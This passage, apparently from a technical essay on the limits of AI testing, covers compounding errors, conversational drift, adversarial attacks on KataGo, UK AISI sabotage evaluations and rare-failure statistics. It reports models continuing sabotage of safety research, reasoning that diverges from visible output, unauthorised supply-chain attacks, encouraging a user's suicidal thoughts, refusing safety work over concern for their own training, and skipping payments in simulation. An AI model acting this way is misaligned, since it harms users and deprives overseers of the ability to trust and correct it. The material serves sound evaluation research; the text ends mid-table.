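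The improvement from T² to T depends on strong assumptions. The expert must know the right action in every state the learner reaches, and must be able to recover from the learner's mistakes within a few steps, which keeps u small. If one action does permanent damage, such as deleting user data, u can be as large as T, and the second bound is then no better than the first. The two error rates can also differ. A learner that is wrong 1% of the time on the expert's recordings could be wrong 5% of the time in its own states, and further training lowers that rate only if this type of learner can imitate the expert there.

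The same arithmetic applies to tests. An agent that picks the right next action 99% of the time when all its earlier actions were correct might make one mistake in a 100-step job, or dozens, and testers can only find out which by letting it run.

### Errors that stay in the context

Language models have an extra reason to do badly after a mistake, because their earlier output becomes part of their input. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) isolated this effect with a very simple task in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. A model gets a list of common words, each assigned a whole number between −99 and 99. Each turn, it gets one of the words, looks up its number and adds it to a running total.

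If a model had a constant 1% error rate, half of its runs would still be free of errors after about 69 steps. Qwen3-32B, the best model in the first experiment, was almost perfect on the first step, but fewer than half of its runs were free of errors by turn 15. Its accuracy on individual turns also fell. Carrying forward a wrong total doesn't explain this drop, because the researchers marked a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was wrong.

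Accuracy could fall because the conversation is long or because it contains errors. To separate the two causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. When the history was entirely correct, the largest models, such as Kimi-K2 and DeepSeek-V3, stayed nearly perfect, so length alone hardly affected them. But their accuracy fell as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. They attribute it to models learning to produce likely continuations, since the most likely continuation of a string of wrong sums is another wrong sum.

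A program wrote the planted answers, so this experiment measures how models react to errors written in their own format, not to errors they made. Asvin G. and Lindsey found that models treat their own text somewhat differently from other text. Still, accuracy also fell in the runs where models wrote every answer themselves.

Reasoning before each answer seems to solve the problem, at least for this task. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were as accurate at turn 100 after an entirely wrong history as after a correct one, possibly because their reasoning never referred back to the earlier answers. Most leading models now reason before answering, so this pure form of self-conditioning may no longer be much of a concern for them. But an agent's earlier mistakes can still affect its work. Even if the coding agent paid no attention to what it wrote at step 5, the function would still have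 the wrong name.

How quickly errors build up also depends on the difficulty of each step. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) studied the same family of Qwen3 models using a counter that the model writes out and raises by one each turn. It reports that this counter held up where the running total had failed. A test on short or easy steps can therefore make an agent look more reliable than it will be on real work.

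### Safety training on the student's own text

If a model's own errors lead it into states that a better model never reaches, safety training on the better model's text should leave a gap. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this in *Can Native Safety Travel?*. They used distillation, in which a student model learns to match a teacher's predictions. The teacher had learned from safety-oriented text throughout its pretraining, and the student was a standard model of the same size (1.7 billion parameters).

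In off-policy distillation, the teacher writes a response and the student learns to predict each token as the teacher does. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the response and the teacher supplies its probabilities for each next token. The teacher can then correct the student halfway through a harmful answer that the teacher would never have started.

Afterwards, the researchers trained every model further on school mathematics problems, since harmless training of this kind often wears away safety behaviour. They measured how often each model complied with harmful requests, averaged over four benchmarks:

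| Model | Before the maths training | After |
|---|---|---|
| Student, ordinary safety training only | 2.58% | 14.16% |
| Student, distilled on the teacher's text | 0.31% | 15.47% |
| Student, distilled on its own text | 0.16% | 5.16% |
| Teacher | 0.16% | 0.80% |

The two distilled students looked equally safe before the mathematics training, but afterwards the one that had learned from the teacher's text complied three times as often.

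The comparison is flawed because the two versions also used different formulas for the distance between the student's predictions and the teacher's. *PolicyAlign* (2026), which also trains a student on its own responses, recommends the on-policy version's formula because it pushes the student away from behaviour to which the teacher assigns low probability. Some of the gap between 15.47% and 5.16% may therefore come from the formula rather than from who wrote the text. Shang and colleagues also found that training on the student's own text isn't enough. When they replaced the teacher with one that had received only ordinary safety training, the student ended up at 15.82%. When at least 20% of the later training data was harmful, on-policy distillation lost its advantage over ordinary safety training.

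On-policy training also relies on DAgger's assumption that the teacher can recover from the student's mistakes, which does not always hold. *EOPSA* (2026) defines a "teacher rescue rate", the probability that the teacher can bring a response back to safety after the student has written a given number of unsafe tokens. The rate falls steeply as that number grows, and beyond some point the teacher's corrections become noise that makes the student worse. The method therefore limits the length of responses in training and raises the limit as the student improves.

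### Changing the users

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) introduced the term in its title for a change that an algorithm causes in the distribution of its own inputs. If a crash-prediction system trained on summer data is later used in snow, its input distribution also shifts, but the shift isn't auto-induced because the weather caused it.

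Their main example is a news recommender whose developers judge it by how accurately it predicts clicks. Suppose it predicts correctly 90% of the time for half its users and 60% for the other half, so its accuracy is 75%. If it shows stories that drive away half of the less predictable users, its accuracy rises to 80%, even though it predicts no one's clicks better than before. It could also keep the same users and change what they like, by showing them one kind of story until they click on little else.

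Not all such shifts are bad. A collision alarm that works well also changes its own inputs, by preventing collisions.

Whether a system exploits this opportunity can depend on apparently minor details of its training. In one experiment, a program had to predict two random numbers that each average zero, so the best guess for each was zero. The researchers designed the task so that a guess above 0.5 for one number made the other less variable on the next round, and so easier to predict. With ordinary training, the program learned to guess zero. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs several learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst with copies of the best. This often produced learners that guessed high, because the selection step rewards learners whose earlier guesses made later numbers easier to predict.

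Krueger and colleagues tried to remove the incentive by rotating the learners among copies of the environment, so that no learner stayed to benefit from its own effects. That worked in the simple tests but not in a simulated news recommender. They built the shift into that simulation, so the experiment shows which kinds of training lead learners to exploit a shift but doesn't measure how large the shift is in real services.

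Stored data can't reveal this kind of behaviour, because the people recorded in it can't respond to new recommendations. A one-turn replay has the same limit. Testers need users who can change, either real people in a small trial or simulated users. Results from simulated users are only as good as the simulation of how people change.

### Drift in long conversations

The best-known case of drift is in the system card for Claude Opus 4 (2025). Anthropic had two copies of the model talk to each other, with few instructions except that they were free to do what they liked. In 90–100% of the conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness. They then thanked each other profusely, and by turn 30 most had moved on to cosmic unity, Sanskrit phrases, strings of emoji or empty messages. Across 200 conversations of 30 turns each, the word "consciousness" appeared about 96 times per conversation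 on average, and one conversation contained 2,725 spiral emoji. Anthropic called the end state a "spiritual bliss" attractor and said it had emerged without intentional training.

It also appeared in automated safety audits, in which the model had a specific task or role. About 13% of those interactions reached it within 50 turns. In one, where an auditor was trying to provoke dangerous behaviour, Claude began by describing a network of darknet nodes and cryptocurrency mixers and ended with lines about a gateless gate.

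The end state varies between models, so testers can't describe it once and reuse the description for every model. For the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic repeated the experiment with 200 conversations between two copies of each model. The blissful ending occurred in 32% of Claude Opus 4.1's conversations and in none for models from the 4.5 generation onwards. Claude Opus 4.6's conversations ended in exchanges of single emoji 57% of the time. Mythos Preview stayed coherent, but 55% of its conversations ended with the copies repeatedly discussing why they couldn't finish.

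The blissful state may not have vanished as completely as these counts suggest. *Worldviews in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached it within the first half of a dialogue and stayed there, as did Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3 235B. The paper's definition of the state includes a phase called "symbolic compression", which could well cover the bare emoji exchanges that Anthropic counts separately.

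Other models, like Claude, have characteristic places where their conversations end up. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had models debate 20 controversial topics for 20 turns, against copies of themselves and against each other. They converted each message into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. By this measure, conversations between copies of the same model started out close to the other conversations and finished in a region of their own, even when the researchers removed the instruction to take opposite sides. In mixed pairs, the models influenced each other unequally. Claude Haiku's partners picked up its habits, such as commenting on the conversation itself, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. Where a mixed pair ended up still depended on where each model went when talking to itself, so a model's conversations with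 itself partly predict where its conversations with a different model will go.

Other kinds of drift seem more harmful than bliss and emoji. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) measured how far three open models moved from their usual assistant character, using a direction in the models' internal activity that separates that character from other roles. In conversations of up to 15 turns with simulated users, the models stayed in character when helping with code or writing, but drifted in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. In one case, Llama 3.3 70B eventually encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts. Across many role-playing prompts, distance from the assistant character correlated moderately (0.39 to 0.52) with giving harmful answers on the next turn.

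The same study contains the best argument that tests for drift don't need to be long. The user's latest message alone explained 53–77% of the variation in the model's position, and Lu and colleagues conclude that it matters more than where the model was before. If so, a tester could produce most of the effect with one well-chosen message. But their analysis didn't include the model's earlier position as a predictor, so it can't show how much the history adds. They also point out that the latest message depends on the history. For example, a user who asks a chatbot at turn 14 what the air tastes like when its tokens run out was probably encouraged by the chatbot's earlier replies.

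### How long and how many runs

Testers who let the model run may still see none of this if the conversations are short. When Anthropic allowed the two copies of Opus 4 to end their conversation, the copies stopped after about 7 turns, typically before anything spiritual had happened. At the 13% rate from the audits, 22 interactions of 50 turns (1,100 turns in total) give a 95% chance of seeing the blissful state at least once. The same number of turns split into 157 conversations of 7 turns would probably not have shown it.

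Whether testers need longer runs or just more of them depends on how the problem starts. If every step has a 1 in 1,000 chance of triggering it, regardless of earlier steps, then ten runs of 100 steps have the same 63% chance of catching it as one run of 1,000. Raising that to 95% takes about 3,000 steps in total. But if the problem can't start until step 200, 100-step runs will never find it. Self-conditioning and drift are closer to the second case because the risk depends on what has already built up in the run.

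It is safest to make some test runs at least as long as the longest runs expected in real use, which keep getting longer. In 2025, GPT-5 could already add up 2,176 numbers in a single turn of the running-total task with at least 80% accuracy, so a 100-step test would have shown very little about where it fails.

Testers also need many of these long runs to observe rare states. The coding agent deletes user data in 1 run out of 10,000, so testers need about 30,000 complete runs for a 95% chance of seeing it once. If a run takes 100 steps, that is 3 million steps. Nearly all of them would be spent on jobs where nothing goes wrong, because the agent would break the build in only about 150 of the 30,000 runs.

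## Situations the model's own behaviour does not reach

However long testers let a model run, they see only the situations it gets into. The policy affects a run's probability only through its choices in the states that the run visits. If two coding agents act identically in every state either of them ever visits and differently everywhere else, they therefore give every possible run the same probability. Testers can't tell them apart from any number of ordinary runs, even if one of them would wipe a database in some state that neither reaches. If an agent reaches that state in only 1 run in a million, 10,000 runs have about a 1% chance of including it.

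This matters because other agents, users and accidents can put a model in states it would have avoided. The coding agent can inherit a project full of disabled tests. A user can paste in half a conversation with a different chatbot and ask the model to continue it. A server can crash halfway through an update and leave records that a completed update would not have produced.

Good behaviour in familiar states may not carry over to states the model doesn't normally reach, because a policy can do well on its usual path by relying on coincidences that hold only there. *Explore-Go* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example, in which an agent has to walk to the centre of a cross-shaped maze. It trains on four tasks, each with its own starting position and background colour. Along the best routes, the colour perfectly predicts the right move, so the agent can solve all four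 tasks by learning something like "on blue, go down", without learning where the centre is. An agent that trained mainly on those routes could not cope with a new background colour.

### One filled line in Amidar

Experiments by Witty and colleagues show how serious this problem can be in a real game, Amidar, which resembles Pac-Man. The player moves around a grid of 88 line segments, earns reward the first time it covers each segment, and loses if it touches any of five enemies. The game always starts the same way and has no randomness, so an agent could score well by learning little more than one good route.

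The researchers trained an agent using a deep Q-network, a neural network that takes the screen as input and estimates the future reward from each possible move. The agent makes the move with the highest estimate. They also rebuilt the game so that they could change any part of it. In their simplest test, they filled in a single segment before the agent started and changed nothing else. This put the agent, if anything, closer to finishing the level, but it earned only about a tenth of its usual reward.

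They also tried four broader kinds of unfamiliar start:

| Start | How the researchers produced it |
|---|---|
| Human start | Four people played 30 games each, and the agent took over from a point 100 to 900 steps into a game |
| Agent swap | The agent took over from an agent with a different network or training routine |
| Random actions | The agent played normally, then made 10 or 20 random moves before regaining control |
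| Altered board | The researchers filled or added segments, moved or removed enemies, or moved the player |

The agent did worst when the researchers filled in up to four segments or moved the player. It mostly stood still, and often lost without covering a single segment. Its own estimates did not reveal the problem, because it always overestimated how well it would do from unfamiliar positions. From the normal start, its estimates were only slightly off, and were too low about as often as too high.

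The altered boards might simply have been harder, so the researchers trained new agents on each kind. Those agents got 77% of the normal reward on boards with filled segments and 90% with the player moved, which means that both kinds were quite playable. (With enemies removed, a specially trained agent managed only 14%, so the results for that change are hard to interpret.)

The real game can't produce a board with a distant segment already filled, so the agent's failure there is evidence about what it had learned, not a forecast of what will go wrong in use. Starting the agent from a position in a human's game is closer to a forecast, since a person could pass the controls over. Human games are also useful because people may play for novelty or fun, and so reach positions that an agent maximising its score would skip. But these positions differ from the agent's usual ones in many ways at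 once, so a bad score doesn't show which difference caused it.

Studies have found that broader training helps. Witty and colleagues trained one agent with 50 random moves at the start of each game, which nearly doubled its reward from human starts and on the altered boards. Longer training on the normal game made agents slightly worse at unfamiliar positions. Weltevrede and colleagues later turned the random opening into a general method. Their agent explores for a random number of steps, ignoring reward, and then trains from wherever it ends up. This improved its results even in test levels whose states it could not have reached in training. In the coloured maze, for example, an agent that has seen every position against every colour is less likely to link position with colour.

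The Amidar agent was a small 2018-era network trained on one game. Current language models train on far more varied material, so the agent's collapse over one segment is weak evidence of how fragile they are. The method of taking control partway through someone else's run can still be used to test language models.

### Beating KataGo

KataGo, a Go program, plays far better than any human, so its results are harder to blame on a mediocre agent than Amidar's. Go players take turns placing stones on a grid and capture enemy stones by surrounding them. KataGo learned by self-play, so its own policy chose the moves for both sides in nearly all its training games.

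Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an adversary solely to beat the Go program KataGo. They froze KataGo and had the adversary learn by playing against it repeatedly. The adversary could query KataGo's network for the move it would play in any position, but could not see the network's weights. It started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

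The first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. A simple rule against early passing fixed that, and the adversary then lost all 1,000 games. The researchers then trained another adversary against the patched program, and it learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then capture the whole ring. It won 97% of games when KataGo looked far enough ahead to outplay the best humans. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on good home hardware, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games.

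The adversary is bad at Go, and amateurs beat it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often that estimate fell only one move before KataGo lost the ring.

KataGo itself places the stones that form the ring, so these positions come partly from its own policy. But it reaches them only against an opponent that plays very differently from KataGo, and such games were presumably too rare in self-play for it to learn from. Because the opponent is part of the environment, changing it can move a state from off-policy to on-policy without changing the model.

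Ordinary use hadn't revealed the weakness either. Enthusiasts and professionals had played KataGo since 2019, and as far as the researchers know, nobody had exploited it. Once the attack was public, people could copy it. One of the researchers, a strong Go player, used it without computer help to win more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online. The attack's 97% win rate does not estimate how often KataGo loses to ordinary opponents, and how often KataGo faces the attack depends on who knows about it.

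This search was less independent of the tested model than a human start is, because the adversary learned from KataGo's replies. That helped it find KataGo's particular weaknesses, but some of what it found was more general. The same adversary won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs it had never played.

### Defences that passed the old test

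In December 2022, KataGo's developer began training it on a small share of games (0.08% at first) that started from positions with the ring attack under way. By May 2023, the original adversary won none of 50 games against an updated network. But when Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained the adversary further against the updated networks, it was soon winning 47% of games, still by capturing rings. A developer who tested the fix only with the old attack would have concluded that the problem was solved.

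In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested three defences against newly trained adversaries. They tried later KataGo networks, which had been trained more on rings. They also alternated attack and defence for nine rounds, training KataGo against each new adversary. Finally, they replaced KataGo's type of network, which processes the board in small patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board more directly.

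| Defended program | New adversary's win rate | Positions the defender examined per move |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 4,096 |
| KataGo, December 2023, different attack | 91% | 512 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 56% | 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds, final adversary | 42% | 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds, fresh adversary | 81% | 512 |
| Vision transformer | 78% | 65,536 |

The different attack in the second row did not use a ring. KataGo needlessly gave away two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stopped it from recapturing. The other adversaries used variants of the ring. Humans find these variants similar and about equally easy to defend against, but KataGo had apparently learned to handle particular rings rather than rings in general.

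The defences helped somewhat. The fresh adversary in the fifth row won only 4% of games when the defender examined 4,096 positions, and after nine rounds KataGo beat the earlier adversaries almost every time. Attacks generally came to require more computing power. But Tseng and colleagues found a successful attack every time, often with a small fraction of the computing power that had gone into the defender (less than 5% for the fresh adversary).

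The researchers suspect that self-play itself causes the weakness, because training only against an exact copy of itself does little to make a program explore strange positions. The transformer result supports this slightly, since it rules out the older type of network as the cause, but the weakness could still be common to neural networks in general. Either way, a tester can't conclude much from a model's success against a fixed set of known attacks, especially if the developer has trained the model on them.

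### Sabotage in safety research

Language-model testers use a method much like the agent swap, in which they give a model a half-finished job where another model has already started to misbehave, and see what the tested model does next. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, used this method in 2026 on four of Anthropic's Claude models: Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, and pre-release versions of Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview.

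AI companies now use their own models for safety research. A model that quietly did this work badly could make later models less safe, and the company might never notice. UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes two tests for such behaviour. In the unprompted test, the model gets a research task with opportunities for sabotage, but nothing in its history prompts it to take them. In the continuation test, the history already contains the start of a sabotage attempt.

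The 297 scenarios place the model inside an AI company as a research agent working alone. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) explains how the institute built such scenarios for an earlier round. Each one combines a research aim, such as making models less likely to raise false alarms about wrongdoing, with a method, such as writing training data or choosing which monitor to use. The testers also vary whether the research would change the tested model itself, which could give it a motive to interfere. The scenarios run in an imitation of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, that the researchers built by studying the real program's traffic. A second language model simulates the results of the agent's tool calls.

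Another language model grades each run by reading the transcript alongside notes on what good work would look like in that scenario and how a model might sabotage it. People then review the transcripts it flags. Souly and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in this step. They had found no confirmed case of sabotage, so they had no real examples for tuning the grader. If it missed subtle sabotage, the human reviewers might never have seen those transcripts.

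None of the four Claude models sabotaged research unprompted. The grader flagged a few runs, but the reviewers attributed these to grader errors. The earlier round also found no sabotage in Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 or a pre-release version of Opus 4.5, but two of those models often refused the work. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* lists their objections, which included concerns about taking part in their own training. A model that refuses a task has no chance to sabotage it, so the results for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7, which almost never refused, are more informative.

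Invented scenarios can catch models misbehaving unprompted. In September 2026, UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra, in simulations, attacked software supply chains without permission more often than earlier OpenAI models. This weakens the suspicion that models always behave well in invented scenarios, but it doesn't show that the sabotage test would have caught a saboteur, because it was a different evaluation.

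### Continuing what another model began

For the continuation test in *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, Kirk, Souly and colleagues had a separate model write complete sabotage attempts, with actions and sometimes reasoning. Their pipeline produced these histories over repeated rounds to make them realistic. They then cut each history at various points and gave the tested model everything before the cut as the record of its task so far. The grader checked whether the model exposed and corrected the problem or actively continued the sabotage.

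UK AISI later ran revised versions of both tests for Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. The rates of active continuation were:

| Model | Tests published in April 2026 | Tests published in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | not included |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3% | not included |
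| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | not included | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | not included | 14% |

These rates count only active continuation. A model could score 0% and still leave some of the sabotage in place without telling anybody.

Mythos Preview also tended to hide what it was doing. When it continued sabotage and the history included reasoning about sabotage, its reasoning did not match its visible output in 65% of cases, compared with 5% for Opus 4.6 and 8% for Sonnet 4.6. UK AISI doesn't know why. A human supervisor who read only the output would have missed most of those cases.

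The results changed between April and June, so these percentages are not necessarily fixed properties of the models. Mythos Preview's rate fell from 7% to 2%, and its lead over Opus 4.7 shrank from seven percentage points to one. UK AISI had made the simulated environment more realistic, set the models to reason for longer and replaced the pre-release versions with the released ones, and any of these changes could have caused the drop. The model version can matter, because Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview gives 12% for an earlier version and 7% for a later one. Mythos 5's 14% is harder to attribute to these changes, because the other models in June took the same revised test and scored 1% or 2%.

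### Are these situations too artificial?

A model can inherit sabotage that it did not begin, so its behaviour afterwards is relevant even if it would never have begun the sabotage itself. UK AISI does call the continuation results less direct evidence than the unprompted ones, because the tested model did not start the sabotage.

Companies already hand work from one model to another. When a safety filter stops Fable 5 from handling a request in Anthropic's apps, the request automatically goes to an Opus model. If this happens mid-conversation, Opus answers a history that Fable wrote. In Anthropic's tests with attempted misuse, more than half of the transcripts involved such a switch. These handovers are routine, though nothing suggests that Fable's half of those conversations contained sabotage. Menon and colleagues' stock-trading experiment showed that bad behaviour can pass from one model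 to another in a handover.

A model could also get into such a state by itself, without planning to. UK AISI's account in the later card describes several ways this could happen. A model might misjudge what its user wants and find out only after doing damage. Small bad actions might grow into larger ones, or something in the context might bring out a different character in the model. A single misaligned copy could also plant text in the histories of other copies to get them to continue from it.

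Anthropic has partly answered the charge of artificiality by using histories from real work. It collected internal Claude Code sessions in which a Claude model had done something destructive, such as deleting files without permission. It then cut each session just before that action and had several models continue. In the test for Mythos Preview, the models repeated the destructive behaviour less than half the time.

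Real histories bring a different problem, because testers select them for failure. Suppose two agents each delete files without permission in 1% of their sessions, but in different kinds of session. Testers gather agent A's bad sessions and rerun both agents from just before the deletions. Agent A might delete files in 40% of the reruns and agent B in 5%, although they are equally risky overall. Using agent B's bad sessions instead would reverse the result.

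Anthropic found this pattern in practice. Opus 4.6, for instance, was more destructive when it continued sessions that Opus 4.6 had begun. For Mythos 5, Anthropic therefore drew sessions from several models and averaged the results. That makes the comparison fairer, but a new model that fails in new ways would still look safer than it is. Session histories written for the test, like UK AISI's, avoid this bias but are less realistic.

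### Models that notice

A model might behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Mythos Preview mentioned the possibility of being tested in 12% of the unprompted runs and 2.2% of the continuation runs. When the testers asked directly, all four models could reliably tell the sabotage scenarios from real work.

In the earlier study, Souly and colleagues investigated how models recognise the test. They took real Claude Code jobs from UK AISI staff, ran them through the simulator, and asked models to pick the simulated version from each real and simulated pair. The best model was right 62% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. The simulator was therefore fairly convincing, and models mainly recognised the test by its task, since few real users ask an agent to weaken its successor's desire for self-preservation.

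That may not be fixable, since ordinary work seldom contains the situations that worry testers most. It may also matter less than it seems, because a model could be just as suspicious of such a task in real use.

More recent models have also become better at spotting the simulator. In the June tests, Mythos 5 picked the simulated version of ordinary work 84% of the time. Yet it mentioned being tested in none of the unprompted runs and only 1.3% of the continuation runs. The institute's new methods had nearly eliminated such remarks but did little to stop models from telling the difference when asked, so the absence of remarks is poor evidence that a model can't tell the simulator from real work.

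Recognising a test could shift the results in either direction. A model that suspects it is being tested may behave better than usual, which would make the zero in the unprompted test less reassuring. But it may behave worse because it thinks nothing is at stake. Andon Labs, a company that tests models by having them run simulated vending-machine businesses, saw signs of this in Fable 5. At one point the model reasoned that it could skip paying a customer because the customers were only part of the simulation.

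A model could also notice that it didn't write the history it is continuing. Kirk and colleagues found that all four models had little ability to notice this. That is somewhat reassuring, but the earlier experiments showed that models can react to inserted text without mentioning it. If the tested models sometimes disowned the sabotage because it didn't resemble their own output, the measured rates are too low for sabotage that a model begins itself, though not for jobs it inherits.

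### From a continuation rate to a deployment rate

To turn a continuation rate into a forecast, a developer also needs to know how often the model will face a history of this kind:

rate of continued sabotage = q × c

Here q is the share of real runs in which the model finds sabotage already under way, and c is the probability that it continues the sabotage. Suppose c is 7%. If the model finds sabotage under way in 1 run out of 1,000, it will continue it in 7 runs out of 100,000. If it finds sabotage in 1 run out of 100,000, it will continue it in 7 runs out of 10 million. The continuation test estimates c for the histories the testers wrote and gives no information about q.

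The unprompted test gives limited evidence about one part of q, the sabotage that a model starts itself. If the test amounted to 297 independent trials on situations typical of real research, zero cases would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of up to about 1%, or about 10,000 attempts in a million research runs. The scenarios are also not a random sample of real research, so even this limit applies only to situations like them. A model that attempts sabotage only after a rare trigger, or only when it is highly confident that it is unobserved, could pass every time.

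Multiplying this 1% by 7% would not give a safe upper limit either, because the 7% is an average over histories that a different model wrote. A model that has begun sabotage by itself is already in a situation where it tends to sabotage, so its chance of continuing is probably much higher than 7%. Anthropic's finding about destructive sessions also suggests this.

UK AISI considers it possible but unproven that models with higher continuation rates are more likely to begin sabotage. Its results can't show whether this is true, because every model it tested had an initiation rate of zero. Testing the link would require models that sometimes begin sabotage, perhaps ones trained to do so.

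For inherited work, the continuation rate is much more useful. A company can search its own logs for cases where one agent took over from another, and estimate how often the first agent had already done something wrong. That gives a rough value of q for handovers, and c can then be interpreted directly, provided that the inherited problems resemble the ones in the test. Even without q, the rate is useful for comparing models. On the June figures, a company would have a good reason to prefer Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5 for taking over other agents' unfinished safety research.

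## Why ordinary sampling misses rare harmful outcomes

A test can use the right situations and still miss a failure that is too rare to turn up. The input may be rare, as when the model usually fails on an unusual prompt that hardly anyone sends. Or the output may be rare, as when the model nearly always answers an ordinary prompt well but occasionally fails.

Researchers often study variation across prompts separately from variation across answers to the same prompt. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) had each model give only its most probable answer, so only the prompt varied. Angell and colleagues instead sampled thousands of answers to the same prompt. They point out that most safety tests try many prompts but take only one or a few answers to each.

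Suppose two chatbots each give harmful replies to 1 in 1,000 messages on average. Chatbot A always fails on 1 in 1,000 messages and never on the rest, while Chatbot B has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing on any message. If testers send each chatbot 1,000 different messages and read one reply to each, they should expect one failure from each chatbot, on average. They can roughly estimate the average failure rate, but they can't tell how many messages are dangerous or how likely each one is to cause a failure.

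Testers could tell A from B by repeating the message that failed. Over ten more tries, A would fail every time, while B would have about a 1% chance of failing at least once. A's developer can filter out the messages that cause harmful answers, but this wouldn't fix B, because its failures aren't tied to particular messages. Someone who asks B the same question 3,000 times has a 95% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. B would have passed every test if the testers had taken only its most probable answer to each message.

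Sampling a few extra answers per prompt does little to catch rare failures. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) reports that judging a prompt by a single answer gives the wrong safe or unsafe label for 7.6% of prompts, and recommends sampling at least three. Three answers will often expose a prompt that flips between refusal and compliance, but they catch a failure that occurs once in 1,000 answers only 0.3% of the time. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) found harmful replies at every temperature it tested (the setting that controls how random a model's word choice is) and warns against relying on three or fewer answers.

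### The chance of seeing a failure

If each run fails independently with probability p, then n runs are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so

P(at least one failure) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a coding agent deletes user data in 1 run out of 10,000, a test of 1,000 runs has about a 9.5% chance of showing a deletion. If ten teams each ran such a test, about nine would see no deletions and could wrongly report that the agent never deletes data.

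The same formula gives an upper limit on the failure rate when a test finds no failures. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This result is known as the rule of three, and it means that after n runs without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. After 1,000 such runs, the limit is 0.3%, which is 30 times the agent's real rate.

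Drug companies use this rule for side effects that never appeared in trials. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulators also want companies to use it when a side effect is first reported after a drug goes on sale, although the rule can make the side effect look more common than it is. If 3,000 patients took the drug in trials, the rule gives 1 in 1,000, even if the true rate is 1 in a million. The rule gives an upper limit, so a developer who treats the result as an estimate will usually be too pessimistic.

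The upper limit on the failure rate can also be too low if testers miss failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells medical reviewers who find no recorded harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it. The same question applies to the automated graders that read a model's transcripts. If a grader catches only half of all failures, the limit after 1,000 runs without a flag rises from 0.3% to 0.6%.

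The runs must also be independent, and whether they are depends on the kind of rare failure. Suppose the 1,000 runs consist of 100 programming jobs, each repeated ten times. They count as 1,000 trials for a failure that could happen at random on any job, but as only 100 trials for a failure that certain jobs always cause, so the limit for that second kind is 3%.

### From test size to deployment size

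A failure that occurs in 1 reply out of 10 million has only a 9.5% chance of appearing when a developer replays a million real conversations. For a 95% chance, the developer would need about 30 million replies. OpenAI gives 1 in 200,000 as the limit of deployment simulation, and this failure is 50 times rarer than that.

People send language models billions of queries a day. The table shows how many failures to expect from a service that handles a billion messages a day.

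| Failure rate | Chance of seeing it in 1,000 tests | Chance in 1 million tests | Failures per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | over 99.9% | 100,000 |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.1% | 63% | 1,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | 0.01% | 9.5% | 100 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 1 |

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* that events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent after release. Even fairly sensitive tests can miss such events. Before the GPT-5.4 release, Williams and colleagues predicted that no new kind of misalignment would reach about 0.003% of traffic, their detection threshold. At a billion messages a day, a problem just under that threshold would occur nearly 30,000 times a day.

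The last column gives averages. A service with a million queries a day and a failure rate of 1 in a million averages one failure a day, but about 37% of days pass without any. A first day without failures after release is therefore weak evidence of safety.

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) criticises earlier work on unstable answers for reporting how often answers agree, when developers need to know how many incidents to expect. To estimate that, they have to know how common risky prompts are. If a model gives a harmful reply to 1 in 10,000 harmful requests, and 1 message in 1,000 is such a request, a billion messages produce about 100 harmful replies. A developer who didn't know the second figure might apply the first to all billion messages and expect 100,000.

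### Ten thousand answers to the same question

To measure how often rare outputs occur, Angell and colleagues tested five safety-trained models on the 313 harmful requests described earlier, without any jailbreak (trick wording meant to get past a model's refusals). The table shows the share of requests that got at least one harmful answer.

| Model | Single most probable answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
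|---|---|---|
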